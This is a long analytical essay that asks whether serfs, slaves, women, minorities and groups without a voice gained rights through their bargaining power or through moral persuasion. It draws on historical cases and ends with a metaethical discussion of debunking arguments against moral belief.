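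After the revolt, planters attacked white Baptist and Methodist missionaries and burned their chapels, which greatly helped the abolitionists. The historian Padraic Scanlan, in *Slaves and Peasants in the Era of Emancipation*, thinks this violence forced Parliament to act. Haigh (2020) traces how the persecution, and the missionaries who came home to describe it, moved evangelicals in Britain. Attacks on people like themselves apparently moved these evangelicals more than the killing of slaves did. The revolt seems to have brought emancipation forward because it took place while a movement in Britain could use it.

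### Who received compensation

Parliament paid the slave owners £20 million, or about £25 for each of the 800,000 people it freed. Stanley had first offered a loan of £15 million. The freed people received nothing, and as "apprentices" they had to keep working for their former owners for several years. Viscount Howick, who opposed Stanley's plan, calculated that an apprentice would receive food and goods worth twopence a day for labour worth two shillings and sixpence. He added that the slaves, if anyone, might claim compensation from their masters.

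Committed defenders of the planters held fewer than 20 seats in the Commons by then, so their own votes cannot explain such a sum. They had other sources of strength. Most members of Parliament owned property, and Kaufmann and Pape report that they feared setting a precedent against it. Parliament also wanted the colonial assemblies to carry out the change, and no assembly had adopted any of the eight bills that London sent them in 1826. The owners could no longer save slavery, but they could make its end slow and expensive. The slaves had no comparable hold over the people who were drafting the terms. (A new campaign in Britain, and the apprentices' growing unwillingness to work under coercion, ended apprenticeship in 1838, two years early.)

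Haiti's former slaves had to pay for their freedom after they had won it. In 1825 France sent warships and demanded 150 million francs to compensate colonists for lost property, and Haiti's government agreed. American slave owners, who had lost a war, received almost nothing. Congress paid owners in Washington, D.C. up to $300 per slave in 1862, but the Fourteenth Amendment later prohibited compensation for the rest. In all these cases the amount depended much more on what each side could still do to the other than on who had been wronged.

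### War and flight in the United States

American slavery was not declining in 1860. Nearly four million people were enslaved, and their market price was close to its peak. Abraham Lincoln won the presidency that year on a promise to keep slavery out of the western territories, though not to abolish it where it existed. Some of his voters thought slavery a sin, while others mainly wanted western land for white farmers. Together they elected Lincoln, and his victory led southern states to secede, which began a war that neither group had voted for.

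Slaves began to change the purpose of the American Civil War within weeks of its start. In May 1861 three men whom the Confederates had put to work on an artillery position escaped by boat to Fort Monroe, a Union post in Virginia. The commander, Benjamin Butler, refused to return them, arguing that the enemy was using them for war. Congress endorsed the principle in August, and perhaps half a million people eventually reached Union lines. Their escape deprived the Confederacy of labour, and many went on to work for the Union. English peasants had used the same kind of economic power after the Black Death, but the slaves needed a nearby army that would not send them back.

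Lincoln justified the Emancipation Proclamation of January 1863 as a military necessity. It declared slaves free in areas still in rebellion and opened the army to Black men, of whom about 180,000 served. It did not apply to the four slave states that had stayed in the Union, whose loyalty Lincoln needed. This exemption is strong evidence that military need was important, because slavery was as unjust in Kentucky as in Georgia.

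Military need explains the Thirteenth Amendment less well. The House passed it in January 1865, when the Union was close to victory, and the amendment freed the remaining slaves in Kentucky and Delaware, whose owners had not rebelled. Republicans had campaigned for it in 1864. By then many of them believed that slavery had caused the war and would cause another, and many believed that slavery was wrong and that the government could not honourably abandon Black soldiers. The soldiers' service had helped to form that belief, so conviction cannot be completely separated from power.

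### The causes in each case

The evidence supports a different combination of causes in each episode, and it excludes some explanations fairly firmly.

| Episode | Causes the evidence supports | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| French decree, 1794 | Revolt, and France's need for soldiers | Belief in equality as a sufficient cause |
| Haiti's freedom after 1802 | Armed defence by former slaves, helped by disease | A legal right that could survive without force |
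| British ban on the slave trade, 1807 | Popular and religious campaigning, and a willing government | Long economic decline; a slave revolt that forced the decision |
| British naval campaign, 1807–67 | Dissenters' convictions and votes, and the Royal Navy | Profit for Britain; bargaining power of the Africans it protected |
| British emancipation, 1833 | The same movement, a new electorate and the Jamaican revolt | Revolt as a sufficient cause |
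| French emancipation, 1848 | A revolution in Paris that brought abolitionists to power | The Martinique revolt as the cause of the decree |
| American emancipation, 1861–65 | Northern opposition, military need, and flight and service by slaves | Economic decline; moral opposition as a sufficient cause |

The causal claim fits the evidence very well in Saint-Domingue and fairly well in the American war, where slaves could harm one army and help another. It doesn't explain the British ban of 1807 or the naval campaign unless we also count the power of voters and sailors who were in no danger of enslavement. Conviction achieved little in any of these cases until people who held it had votes, a government or an army. But counting the power of allies doesn't explain why they used it for people who could do nothing for them in return.

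## How groups with little force of their own gained rights

The Africans whom British patrols took off slave ships could not fight Britain or pay it, and several much larger groups were in a similar position. Women could not overthrow a government, and the economist Bertocchi points out that in the vast majority of countries they got the vote only after poor men did. We would expect that order if the distribution of power explains the expansion of rights. But women did get the vote in nearly every country that holds elections, so either they had some other kind of power or something besides power contributed.

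### Women and the vote

Acemoglu and Robinson attribute votes for British women mostly to changed values rather than to power. Women belong to every class, so their votes do little to move money from rich to poor, and the elite had no strong reason to resist. Militant suffragettes cut telegraph lines and bombed railway stations, and their leader Emmeline Pankhurst argued that Parliament "never grants reform unless it is terrorised", but Acemoglu and Robinson see no serious threat of revolution in this.

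Their answer makes the order of events harder to explain. If the elite had so little to lose from women's votes, women should have gained the vote before poor men, whose votes threatened the elite far more. Perhaps governments rarely make even a minor concession until someone makes refusing harmful to them. Or perhaps husbands and fathers also had something to lose, which a model of rich and poor leaves out.

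The political scientist Dawn Teele argues that politicians support women's suffrage when they face a close contest and expect women to vote mostly for their party (*Forging the Franchise*, 2018; restated in *Women & the Vote*, 2020). An organised movement helps politicians guess how women will vote, and its branches can bring the new voters to the polls. In the 32 countries she checked, conservative, centrist and left-wing leaders were in office about equally often when women gained the vote. In Chile, conservatives hoped that Catholic women would support them.

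Teele intends the theory for countries where some men gained the vote before women did. These make up about 44 per cent of the countries that have enfranchised women. In another 28 per cent, a colonial power or a conqueror imposed women's suffrage, so local women's bargaining power may have had little effect.

Women's suffrage in New Zealand passed in 1893 because of two votes in the upper house. The lower house had passed suffrage bills in 1891 and 1892, but the upper house had rejected them, and in 1893 the premier, Richard Seddon, lobbied for another rejection. According to NZHistory's *Women win the right to vote*, two opposition members who had previously voted against suffrage switched sides to embarrass him, and the bill passed by 20 votes to 18. Their switch explains why the reform passed that year, but there was a bill to vote on because of the suffrage campaign, whose 1893 petitions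 were signed by almost a quarter of the country's adult women.

The petitioners could not vote against politicians who opposed them, but other people believed their votes would matter. Liquor businesses petitioned against the bill because they expected women to support prohibition. Teele cites Mariel Barnes's rival view that New Zealand's politicians predicted how women would vote from beliefs about women's nature, not from what the movement told them. If Barnes is right, the movement had less influence than Teele's theory requires.

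British suffragists had resources to trade for political support. The non-militant National Union of Women's Suffrage Societies had 53,000 supporters, about ten times as many as the militants. The Commons had passed several private members' bills for women's suffrage, but no government would take one up. Teele (2015), in *Militancy shines on the big screen*, describes how the National Union had grown frustrated with rallies and leaflets by 1912 and made a pact with the small Labour Party. The National Union gave Labour money and campaigners to fight Liberal candidates, and in return Labour committed itself to votes for women.

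The pact produced results when the war brought Labour into the governing coalition. Men could vote only if they had lived in the country for the year before an election, so many soldiers overseas had lost the vote, and politicians needed a new law. Arthur Henderson, who had helped design the pact and was now in the cabinet, threatened to resign if the law left women out. The Commons passed the bill by 385 votes to 55 and the Lords by 134 to 71, according to The Gazette's *Representation of the People Act 1918*.

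Teele disputes the common view that women won the vote as a reward for their war work. She argues that American women after the Civil War, British women after the Boer War and French women after 1918 asked for the vote on those grounds and did not get it, while women in several neutral countries did. The British Act also fits that view badly, because it gave the vote only to women over 30 who met a property qualification, and many of the women who had worked in munitions factories were younger. Parties that feared the new voters had more reason to want such a limit than parties rewarding war work.

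Teele argues that opinion cannot explain the timing of women's suffrage because the Commons already favoured it before the war. That is fair, but beliefs still mattered, because Henderson's threat would have achieved much less in a House that thought women unfit to vote. Bargaining power seems to have turned an opinion that many members already held into law.

The reform was easier to complete in 1928 because women now had some political power. The 1918 Act had enfranchised 8.5 million of them, according to UK Parliament's *Women get the vote*, and no party wanted to offend so many voters. A Conservative government lowered women's voting age to 21, and only ten MPs voted against the bill at its second reading.

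In Switzerland, only a referendum of men could change the constitution, so a pact with a party could not have worked in the same way. Studer (2003), in *Universal Suffrage and Direct Democracy*, reports that two-thirds of the men who voted in 1959 rejected women's suffrage, as did all but three cantons. In February 1971, 65.7 per cent voted in favour. Nobody had threatened the men between the two votes, and a woman could do little to reward or punish a man for his vote, at least outside his own home.

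Pressure still helped to decide when the men voted. In 1968–69 the government wanted to ratify the European Convention on Human Rights with a reservation, because Swiss women could not vote. Women marched on Bern in protest, the upper house dropped the plan, and by December 1969 the government had produced a suffrage bill. Embarrassment abroad could help bring about a vote, but the men still had to approve the bill. Studer attributes the men's changed vote to several developments, including women's employment, the contraceptive pill and a general feeling that politics no longer endangered femininity. This looks more like a change of belief than a concession, although the causes were partly economic.

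Direct democracy probably delayed women's suffrage in Switzerland. *Explaining a Paradox of Democracy* (2017) uses the results of men's referendums to argue that direct democracy made men more willing to enfranchise women but also gave them more power to lose by doing so, presumably because they decided more by voting. In Appenzell Innerrhoden, men kept refusing until 1990, when the federal court overruled them.

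### War, protest and Black civil rights

American women gained the vote nationally in 1920, but state barriers kept many Black women from using it until the Voting Rights Act of 1965, as *Votes for Women* notes in a review of economic research. Black men had held the same legal right since 1870, but southern states had taken away most of its value. Black Americans made up about a tenth of the population and could not hope to win an armed revolt.

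*The Unsteady March*, a 1999 history by Klinkner and Smith, argues that substantial racial progress has required three conditions at once. The country had to be in, or just out of, a war so large that it needed Black soldiers and workers. The enemy's hostility to equality had to lead American leaders to praise equality. And protest at home had to be strong enough to make those leaders act on what they said. According to a review on History News Network, these conditions have coincided only three times, in the Revolution, the Civil War, and the Second World War with the early Cold War. Stagnation or retreat followed each advance. Frederick Douglass had already complained of the pattern in 1865, asking, "Shall we be citizens in war, and aliens in peace?"

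With three successes and three conditions, a pattern could easily fit by accident. The First World War is a useful comparison because it came close to meeting the conditions. Black soldiers served and President Wilson spoke of making the world safe for democracy, but the protest movement was weaker, and in 1919 white mobs attacked Black people in dozens of towns. Zieger (2011), in *Grudgingly, Unwillingly, Almost Insultingly*, finds that mobilisation still improved the practical position of Black Americans in several ways under one of the most racist administrations.

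It is also unclear how the second condition works. Many writers assume that fighting Nazi Germany made white Americans ashamed of their own racism. White (2016) points out that they have rarely checked this against surveys from the 1940s. He reads the surveys as showing that white prejudice softened somewhat but support for federal action, such as a law against lynching, did not grow.

In a 1980 article in the *Harvard Law Review*, the legal scholar Derrick Bell argued that Black Americans gain racial justice only when it also serves white interests, which he called interest convergence. He thought shame had little to do with these gains. He attributed *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against segregated schools, to competition with the Soviet Union for influence in poor countries, the need to reassure Black veterans, and businessmen's hopes for an industrial South. The historian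 Mary Dudziak later found good support for the role of Soviet competition. In its brief in *Brown*, the Justice Department told the Supreme Court that segregation was damaging American foreign relations.

If Bell is right, much of the bargaining power belonged to foreign governments whose friendship the United States wanted. His theory is hard to refute, though, because "white interests" can include almost anything, and someone can usually find one that a reform served. But he did cite evidence that could have contradicted it. The Court largely stopped ordering integration in the 1970s, when it would have required white suburbs to share schools with the cities.

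Military service often brought minorities nothing, even though the state needs soldiers. According to Ronald Krebs in *Fighting for Rights* (2006), service mainly gives a minority an argument for rights. The argument works when leaders have publicly tied citizenship to sacrifice, because they cannot then reject it without contradicting themselves. It fails when they can change the subject. Israel has conscripted Druze men since 1956 but not its Muslim citizens, and Krebs found that Druze leaders got further by appealing to their community's service. A minority can therefore have some power over leaders without threatening to stop fighting, because leaders find it hard to refuse the argument when other people are listening.

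Protest can also work by influencing people who don't take part in it. Omar Wasow, in *Agenda Seeding* (2020), studied Black-led protests between 1960 and 1972. Nonviolent protests led newspapers and members of Congress to discuss civil rights, especially when the police or white mobs attacked the protesters. In counties near nonviolent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points. Violent protests shifted the discussion towards crime and order.

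Riots may have happened in places that were changing anyway, so Wasow used rainfall in April 1968, after the murder of Martin Luther King, to isolate the effect of the violence on votes. Rain kept people at home and should have had no other effect on an election seven months later. He estimates that the violence moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 points, which probably decided a close election. Riots do not always have this effect. Ryan Enos and colleagues found in 2019 that voters in Los Angeles became more willing to fund public schools after the 1992 riot.

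Wasow's result counts against the theory that rights go to those who can do harm, because violent protests in 1968 apparently reduced support. But civil rights protesters also relied on more than persuasion. They had organised for years and chose towns where they expected the police to react brutally in front of cameras. By then many Black families had also moved to northern cities where they could vote, and presidential candidates competed for their votes.

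### Refusing to cooperate

In *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973), the American political scientist Gene Sharp argues that unarmed people can have power because a ruler has none of his own. Other people collect his taxes, run his railways, type his orders and arrest his opponents. If enough of them refuse, he cannot govern, and he cannot punish them all, because punishment requires obedient police. Sharp distinguishes between protesters converting their opponents and opponents giving way because holding out is no longer worthwhile or no longer possible. Only conversion falls outside this report's definition of power.

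Women in Iceland showed how much power they had to withdraw their labour on 24 October 1975, when about 90 per cent of them stopped work, including housework and childcare. Many fathers had to take their children to the office. Parliament passed a law on sex equality the next year. The Montgomery bus boycott of 1955–56 had a less direct result. Black passengers made up most of the bus company's customers and stayed away for more than a year, but the city did not give in until the Supreme Court ruled against segregation on its buses.

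Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to remove a government, expel an occupier or secede. About 53 per cent of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, against 26 per cent of the violent ones. They think most of the difference arose because nonviolent campaigns drew more participants. Many people who would never join a guerrilla band will join a strike, and a large crowd is likely to include relatives of the soldiers facing it.

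The advantage of nonviolent campaigns over violent ones may be smaller than it looks, because people may choose peaceful methods where the regime is already weak. The success rate of nonviolent campaigns has also fallen. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34 per cent of them had succeeded since 2010, compared with 8 per cent of violent ones. Average peak participation had fallen from 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 per cent. Campaigns also relied more on marches and less on strikes, and governments had learned how to divide them.

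These figures mostly concern majorities trying to replace a government, so they offer little evidence about minorities seeking equal treatment from one. Sharp's theory also applies only to people whose cooperation someone needs. A government that wants a people's land but not their labour loses little when they refuse to work.

### Children, disabled people and animals

Some groups, such as children and animals, cannot organise to withhold their cooperation and have to rely on others to act for them. Parliament made cruelty to cattle a crime in 1822 but passed its first general law against cruelty to children only in 1889, even though children have parents who vote and every legislator was once a child. Men in Parliament had less to lose from the earlier law, which interfered mainly with drovers and cab drivers, than from the later one, which interfered with fathers.

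Economic interests also affected children's rights. In 1938 Congress barred most children under 16 from factory work, when millions of adults wanted those jobs. Farmers still relied on child labor, and the law let them keep employing children outside school hours. A 12-year-old can still do many kinds of farm work with a parent's consent.

People with severe cognitive disabilities gained more than their own bargaining power would suggest, at considerable public expense. In 1971 a Pennsylvania parents' association sued the state for excluding their children from school, and the settlement guaranteed the children a free education. Congress extended this right to disabled children nationwide in 1975. Parents could sue, vote and speak to reporters, and few legislators wanted to be seen opposing them. Cost still limited what the children gained. Congress set a target of contributing 40 per cent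 of the average cost per pupil to special education, but it has never paid the full amount.

Relying on relatives for protection is dangerous when a government can escape their notice. In 1940 and 1941, German officials and doctors murdered about 70,000 disabled people in gas chambers. Families became suspicious, and the Catholic bishop of Münster denounced the killings from his pulpit. Hitler stopped the gassings in August 1941, but doctors and nurses kept killing patients by starvation and drugs, which attracted less notice.

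Animals do not have parents who can vote, and the people closest to them often own them. They have gained the most protection where few people profited from harming them. Parliament banned fur farming in England and Wales in 2000, when only about a dozen farms remained. British slaughterhouses kill around a billion chickens a year, and the law regulates how farmers keep the birds but does not ban the business. In the United States, the Department of Agriculture does not apply the 1958 federal law on humane slaughter to poultry, which make up more than nine in ten of the land animals killed for food. Sympathy cannot explain why Parliament banned fur farming but not chicken farming, since it is hard to see why a mink would deserve more sympathy than a hen.

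### Whether allies and persuasion count as power

One model extends Acemoglu and Robinson's to all such cases. It treats inclusion as the outcome of a contest between a dominant group and an excluded one, each of which mostly pursues its own economic interest. Profit from exploiting the excluded group, the cost of including it and hostile values favour exclusion. The group's capacity to resist, its alliances, pressure from other societies and inclusive values favour inclusion. Exploiting chickens yields large profits and they have no capacity to resist, so the model correctly predicts their exclusion. It gives no reason to expect that every group without a voice will eventually be included.

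The model's proponent adds that inclusive values have mostly come after inclusion. In the United States, for example, the Supreme Court struck down laws against marriage between Black and white people in 1967, and a year later only about a fifth of Americans told Gallup they approved of such marriages. By 2021, 94 per cent did. But Swiss men had to change their minds about women's suffrage before they would vote to add it to the constitution, and British opposition to the slave trade also came before its abolition.

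Jack Snyder's *Human Rights for Pragmatists* (2022) attributes the success of rights mainly to alliances. He argues that rights take hold when they serve the interests of a dominant coalition, usually one of people who gain from impersonal rules because they no longer depend on a patron. He therefore advises activists to build the coalition first, and warns that shaming a government from abroad often makes its people defend the abuse. His theory fits the British suffragists' pact with Labour well. It is less informative about people whom no coalition needs, implying only that their rights will probably come late and remain insecure.

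In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue that people can develop an exclusive or an inclusive morality, depending on their surroundings. Where strangers bring disease, raids or competition for food, people learn to distrust them. Where people are safe and have more than they need, they are freer to care about outsiders. On this view, wealth and order let persuasion succeed without giving any group more power. This would help explain why abolitionism and animal protection grew in rich countries, and why war with France set back British abolition in the 1790s.

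American history fits Buchanan and Powell's theory less well, since Klinkner and Smith found racial progress mainly during and after great wars, when the country was least secure. Perhaps a foreign enemy makes people at home see each other more as members of one group. If so, a threat can either widen or narrow sympathy, and Buchanan and Powell would need to say in advance which it will do.

A defender of the causal claim could count all these influences as power, including the support of allies and sympathetic voters. Even hens would then have power if enough shoppers cared about them. The theory would fit every case, just as it could "explain" the Reform Act of 1832 no matter who held power. To keep the theory testable, an ally's strength should count as a group's own only if the group can give something to the ally or take something from it.

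British suffragists pass this test because Labour wanted their money and campaigners. Black voters in northern cities also pass it. Parents of disabled children pass, but the children mostly do not, and animals fail. Swiss women pass only in part, because their march could hurry the government but could not compel men to vote for women's suffrage. The civil rights protesters are the most difficult case. They used organisational power to get the attention of white voters, many of whom had nothing to gain or fear from the protesters. Those voters then had to be persuaded by what they saw.

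## What a history of power would show about moral truth

Suppose that in almost every case, serfs, workers, women and slaves gained rights because they could hurt or help the people who ruled them. Someone who learned this would probably still believe that slavery was wrong, but she might wonder whether her belief was justified. If the planters had won, her school might have taught her the opposite, and she would have been just as sure of it.

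Her worry is the start of a debunking argument, which holds that a belief is unjustified because its causes have nothing to do with its truth. Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, gives the example of a person whose moral beliefs came from a capricious hypnotist. Debunking arguments about morality often appeal to evolution, but Hopster (2018), in *Evolutionary arguments against moral realism*, advises debunkers to use other evidence about the origins of moral beliefs as well. A version based on the history of power could run like this:

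1. People believe in equal rights because the groups that demanded them won.
2. Those groups won for reasons that had nothing to do with whether they really had the rights.
3. A belief is unjustified if its causes have nothing to do with its truth.
4. So the belief in equal rights is unjustified.

Someone can accept this argument and still reject the grounding claim.

### From winning to believing

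The claim that power explains the expansion of rights is about who obtained them, not what people believe, so anyone using it to debunk moral beliefs must also claim that opinion followed reform. Sometimes it did, as with interracial marriage in the United States. But British opposition to the slave trade and Swiss men's support for women's suffrage came before the reforms, so the debunker needs another explanation for those beliefs. For many Dissenters who opposed the slave trade, that explanation could be fear of divine punishment.

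The reason a belief is common can also differ from the reason a particular person holds it. A woman may first hear at school that slavery was wrong, then read Frederick Douglass's account of his childhood and imagine having an owner who could sell her children. Her schooling explains how she first came to believe this, but she now has other grounds for it. To debunk her belief, someone would have to show that her reflection only repeats what the winners taught her. That is possible, since she might have read Douglass differently if she had grown up on a plantation. Huemer himself accepts that most people who now condemn slavery would have thought it acceptable in the American South two hundred years ago.

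### The genetic fallacy and the value of evidence

Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. If a man dreams that his brakes will fail, the dream is a poor reason to believe it, but the brakes may still be worn. Similarly, people could have equal rights even if they had come to believe in them entirely through war and strikes. The debunking argument avoids this fallacy if its conclusion is only that the belief is unjustified, but not if its conclusion is that nobody has any rights.

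The origin of a belief matters when someone uses the belief as evidence. Suppose a woman is undecided about whether a group has some right, then notices that almost everyone around her believes it does. If groups with good claims win people over 60 per cent of the time and groups with bad claims only 30 per cent, this agreement should raise her confidence from 50 to 67 per cent. If good and bad claims both succeed 60 per cent of the time, the agreement is not evidence either way and she should stay at 50. The debunker thinks the history of rights resembles the second case, with success unrelated to truth. Even if he is right, she is only undecided again, and she can still look for other evidence.

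That evidence would have to include moral arguments, such as the argument that a widow with no relatives needs a right to her field more than a farmer with ten armed brothers does. The debunker can reply that people find this argument convincing only because of the same history. But to say that winning had nothing to do with moral truth, he needs some idea of what moral truth is like. If an arrangement is unjust when it ignores the interests of people it affects, then the fact that serfs became able to make lords take account of their interests is plainly relevant.

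If the debunker allows no moral assumptions, he can't show that the moral views that won are false. He can only say that nobody has shown they are true. Memory faces a similar problem, since nobody can prove it reliable without relying on it at some point. But people can check a memory against a photograph or a diary, and it is hard to think of a comparable check for a moral belief. So this reply weakens the debunking argument but doesn't fully answer it.

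### Bernard Williams's critical theory principle

Bernard Williams proposed a narrower test for when power discredits a belief. His "Realism and Moralism in Political Theory", published posthumously in 2005, argues that a government must be able to justify its power to each person it rules. People's acceptance of the justification normally counts in the government's favour. Under his critical theory principle, named after the Frankfurt School's critical theory, their acceptance does not count if the coercive power being justified produced it.

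Some American planters paid preachers to tell slaves that God wanted them to obey. If a slave came to believe this, his belief would not be evidence that slavery was justified, because the planters had used their power over him to produce it. In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), Bernard Williams suggested asking whether people would give up a belief if they understood how they had come to hold it.

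The principle threatens defences of hierarchy at least as much as defences of rights. If the winners of recent struggles taught people to believe in equality, the winners of earlier struggles taught them to believe in natural slavery and the authority of husbands. A debunker therefore can't use the history of power to argue for going back to the old beliefs. The principle often counts more heavily against hierarchy, because those who taught hierarchy usually benefited from it.

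People who benefit from a hierarchy can also deceive themselves. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, describes William Henry Brisbane, a Baptist minister and slaveholder who edited a proslavery newspaper in South Carolina. In 1835 he read an argument that slavery violated slaves' right to personal liberty. He found he could not refute it without giving up his republican principles, but he went on justifying slavery. He later changed his mind and freed the people he owned. His interests explain the delay much better than his reasons do.

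Beliefs in rights can also fail Williams's test. American occupation officials drafted Japan's 1947 constitution, which gave wives equal rights with their husbands, and Japanese schools then taught it. The occupiers could not fairly have cited pupils' agreement to justify the occupation. But a Japanese woman who learned that Americans had written the article on marriage would probably still believe in equality, since she could compare her life with her grandmother's. Her grandmother might well have doubted her own duty to obey if she had asked who taught it to her and why. These are guesses about what people would think, and Williams admitted that it is hard to decide when power has "produced" a belief.

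The principle also doesn't show that a hierarchy is wrong, so a critic still has to argue against the hierarchy directly. For example, parents teach small children to accept their authority, so the children's acceptance does little to justify it, but the authority may still be justified because it keeps the children from running into roads.

### Whether injustice can explain anything

Some philosophers reject the debunker's claim that winning had nothing to do with moral truth. They defend moral explanations, in which a practice ended partly because it was wrong.

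Gilbert Harman questioned whether moral facts help to explain our moral beliefs in *The Nature of Morality* (1977). When a physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks "there goes a proton", the proton helps to explain why she saw the trail. But when someone sees a gang set fire to a cat and thinks that this is wrong, Harman argued, we can explain his reaction by what the gang did and by his psychology and upbringing, without supposing that the act really was wrong.

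Nicholas Sturgeon replied in "Moral Explanations" (1985) that people often explain events by moral facts. Hitler's depravity helps to explain what he did, since he would not have done it if he had not been depraved. Setting fire to the cat was wrong because it caused pain for no good reason. If it had not been wrong, it would have been a different act, and the observer would probably have reacted differently. Sturgeon also cited a historical explanation that strong opposition to slavery arose when and where it did because slavery in the British and French colonies and the United States was much worse than earlier forms.

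Sturgeon's "if it had not been wrong" test is easy to pass. If a feverish patient's thermometer had shown a normal temperature, he would probably not have felt ill, but the reading did not make him ill. Similarly, wrongness might accompany the cause of a reaction without being part of that cause. Railton (1998), in *Moral explanation and moral objectivity*, concludes that discussions of moral explanation have many issues at stake. The issue that matters for the debunking argument is whether people would have reached different beliefs if the moral facts had been different.

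In *The Arc of the Moral Universe* (1997), Joshua Cohen argued that the injustice of American slavery contributed to its end. On his account, slavery conflicted with slaves' basic interests in material well-being, autonomy and dignity, so they fled, worked slowly and sometimes rebelled. This made slavery harder to sustain, especially in wartime. Other people also recognised that slavery was unjust and acted on that belief. He claimed that injustice limits how viable institutions are, but not that unjust institutions always collapse.

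A review of his collected essays, *The Arc of the Moral Universe and Other Essays by Joshua Cohen*, doubts that the limit matters much. People can argue in many ways that justice, properly understood, supports the institution they want to keep. Such arguments failed to save slavery, but they may succeed elsewhere, and the review cites continued American resistance to distributive justice. If so, knowing that an institution is unjust may barely help predict how long it will last.

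A comparison with British slave owners in 1833 suggests that "slavery was unjust" often adds nothing to "slavery harmed slaves, and they resisted". Emancipation harmed the owners' interests and they resisted it, and Parliament compensated them but not the slaves. Calling slavery unjust marks an important difference between the two groups, since the law had ignored the slaves' interests and favoured the owners'. But harm, resistance and power, rather than this difference, explain well enough how hard each group fought and what it received.

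The injustice of the slave trade mattered to outsiders. The Sheffield cutlers who petitioned against the trade expected its abolition to lose them business, so we can't explain their petition without saying that they thought the trade wrong. A sceptic will answer that this belief would have moved them whether or not it was true, but the cutlers had presumably heard about the crowding, floggings and deaths on the ships, which made the trade unjust. If the ships had carried willing, well-paid passengers, abolitionists would have had little to report and few people would have signed.

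So the belief did depend on the features of the trade that made it wrong, such as the crowding, the deaths and the lack of consent. If injustice consists of such features, it explains events as well as they do, much as heat can explain why a pan burned someone although heat is only the motion of molecules. If injustice is something more, nothing in this history shows that the belief also depended on the extra part.

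### Huemer's argument from worldwide liberalisation

Huemer thinks moral facts are something more and have no effects on the physical world. He compares them to mathematical facts, which people can know by thinking even though numbers don't cause anything. He nevertheless argues that history supports his view, because values have become more liberal in almost every country. He defines liberal values as the moral equality of persons, respect for individual dignity, and opposition to gratuitous violence and coercion.

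Huemer's evidence covers many kinds of conduct. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. Every country has outlawed slavery. No country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800, and about half are now. These changes and others, such as the end of the Jim Crow laws in the 1960s, happened too fast for genetic change to explain them. Each change might have its own economic or political cause, but Huemer thinks it would then be a remarkable coincidence that all the changes fit one coherent moral outlook.

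He attributes the pattern to moral insight. In any society, some people are slightly less biased than the rest and notice an error in its values. They rarely see the whole truth. John Locke, for example, argued for religious toleration but refused to extend it to atheists. Such people tend to argue well and to have influential jobs, so they move opinion a little, and the next generation starts from there.

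Injustice could explain the end of slavery without causing it. If moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, and slavery is seriously unjust, people will probably come to see that it is. Since people tend to abolish what they regard as seriously unjust, abolition was likely. The reasoning is sound, but it depends entirely on the assumption that moral beliefs tend to become more accurate. Someone who assumed instead that beliefs tend to shift towards whatever suits rich, literate trading societies could predict abolition equally well.

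Hopster suggests that the best historical explanations of our moral beliefs may not need truths independent of human minds. A good deal of evidence supports this. The changes Huemer lists were not independent of one another, so their agreement is less of a coincidence than he thinks. Lucretia Mott and Elizabeth Cady Stanton, who organised the first American women's rights convention in 1848, had met at an anti-slavery convention in London that refused to seat women as delegates. Countries also copied one another, and the war against Nazi Germany discredited racism in many of them at once. Schooling, trade and industry spread over the same period and could have pushed many values in the same direction.

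Moral insight also does little to explain the timing. Gregory of Nyssa, a Christian bishop, condemned slave-owning in the fourth century, but slavery lasted another fifteen hundred years. Huemer could explain a long delay by saying that few people can think far beyond their own culture. That reply does not explain why the change came in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The growth of wage labour, which gave employers a workable alternative to slavery, may be part of the reason. The historian Christopher Brown, a guest on the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks the story of abolition suggests that moral progress is far from inevitable.

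Huemer considers the theory that wealth and security make people liberal, and objects that the aristocrats of the past were wealthy and secure but oppressed everyone else. The blog post *Testing Moral Progress* answers this objection well. Some effects of wealth appear between societies but not within them. For example, rich societies have much lower fertility than poor ones, even where rich and poor people in the same society have about the same number of children. A society's wealth could similarly change its values even if its richest members weren't the first to become liberal. The post also argues that the record shows change but not convergence, because it isn't clear that moral opinion varies less now than it did thousands of years ago.

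One of Huemer's examples counts against his view. He writes that the British Empire collapsed because the British had a conscience, not because they lacked the power to defend it. But Britain was deeply in debt from the Second World War when it gave up India in 1947, and in the 1950s it hanged more than a thousand Kenyans while putting down a revolt.

A critic of Huemer can say that people extended rights because they disliked being inconsistent, which doesn't require independent moral truths. A man who thinks his neighbours have rights and can find no relevant difference between them and foreigners will feel some pressure to respect foreigners too. But he could also become consistent by respecting nobody, or by deciding that nationality is a relevant difference after all, so a dislike of inconsistency doesn't explain why people so often chose to include more people. Huemer's best remaining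 point is that they saw that the differences didn't matter. Another explanation is that the excluded groups could make trouble for anyone who concluded otherwise, and much of the history of the vote supports it.

### Power as a source of moral correction

In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) argues that moral facts can have effects because they are facts about people's interests. He holds that one arrangement is morally better than another if it is closer to what people would rationally approve if they had full and vivid information and counted the interests of everyone affected equally. He calls this rationality from a social point of view.

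A society that largely ignores a group's interests creates a potential for unrest. The group may stay quiet for a long time because its members have learned to want little, live too far apart to organise, or are afraid. But if repression weakens, or if they gain resources or merely discover that change is possible, their discontent can turn into pressure to take their interests into account. The society's rules then move closer to what Railton defines as right.

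An injustice can cause discontent before anyone recognises it. Railton imagines a society that all its members believe to be just, although it neglects some of them. Morale and respect for authority may decline there well before anyone's opinion changes, and this decline may help to explain the change. According to Railton, long-suffering groups often protest only when someone threatens a customary entitlement, so a movement that sets out to preserve existing entitlements can end up changing the rules in its members' favour.

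Railton's theory predicts which moral rules societies should adopt first. Almost anyone can attack, rob or deceive someone else, so everyone has a reason to support rules against these acts, and societies should adopt such rules early. They should be much slower to condemn slavery, caste or the subordination of women, where one side can do far more harm than the other. The history of rights broadly fits this order. Hobbes's argument that peace must include everyone who is dangerous predicts the same order, but Railton adds that the resulting rules are morally better.

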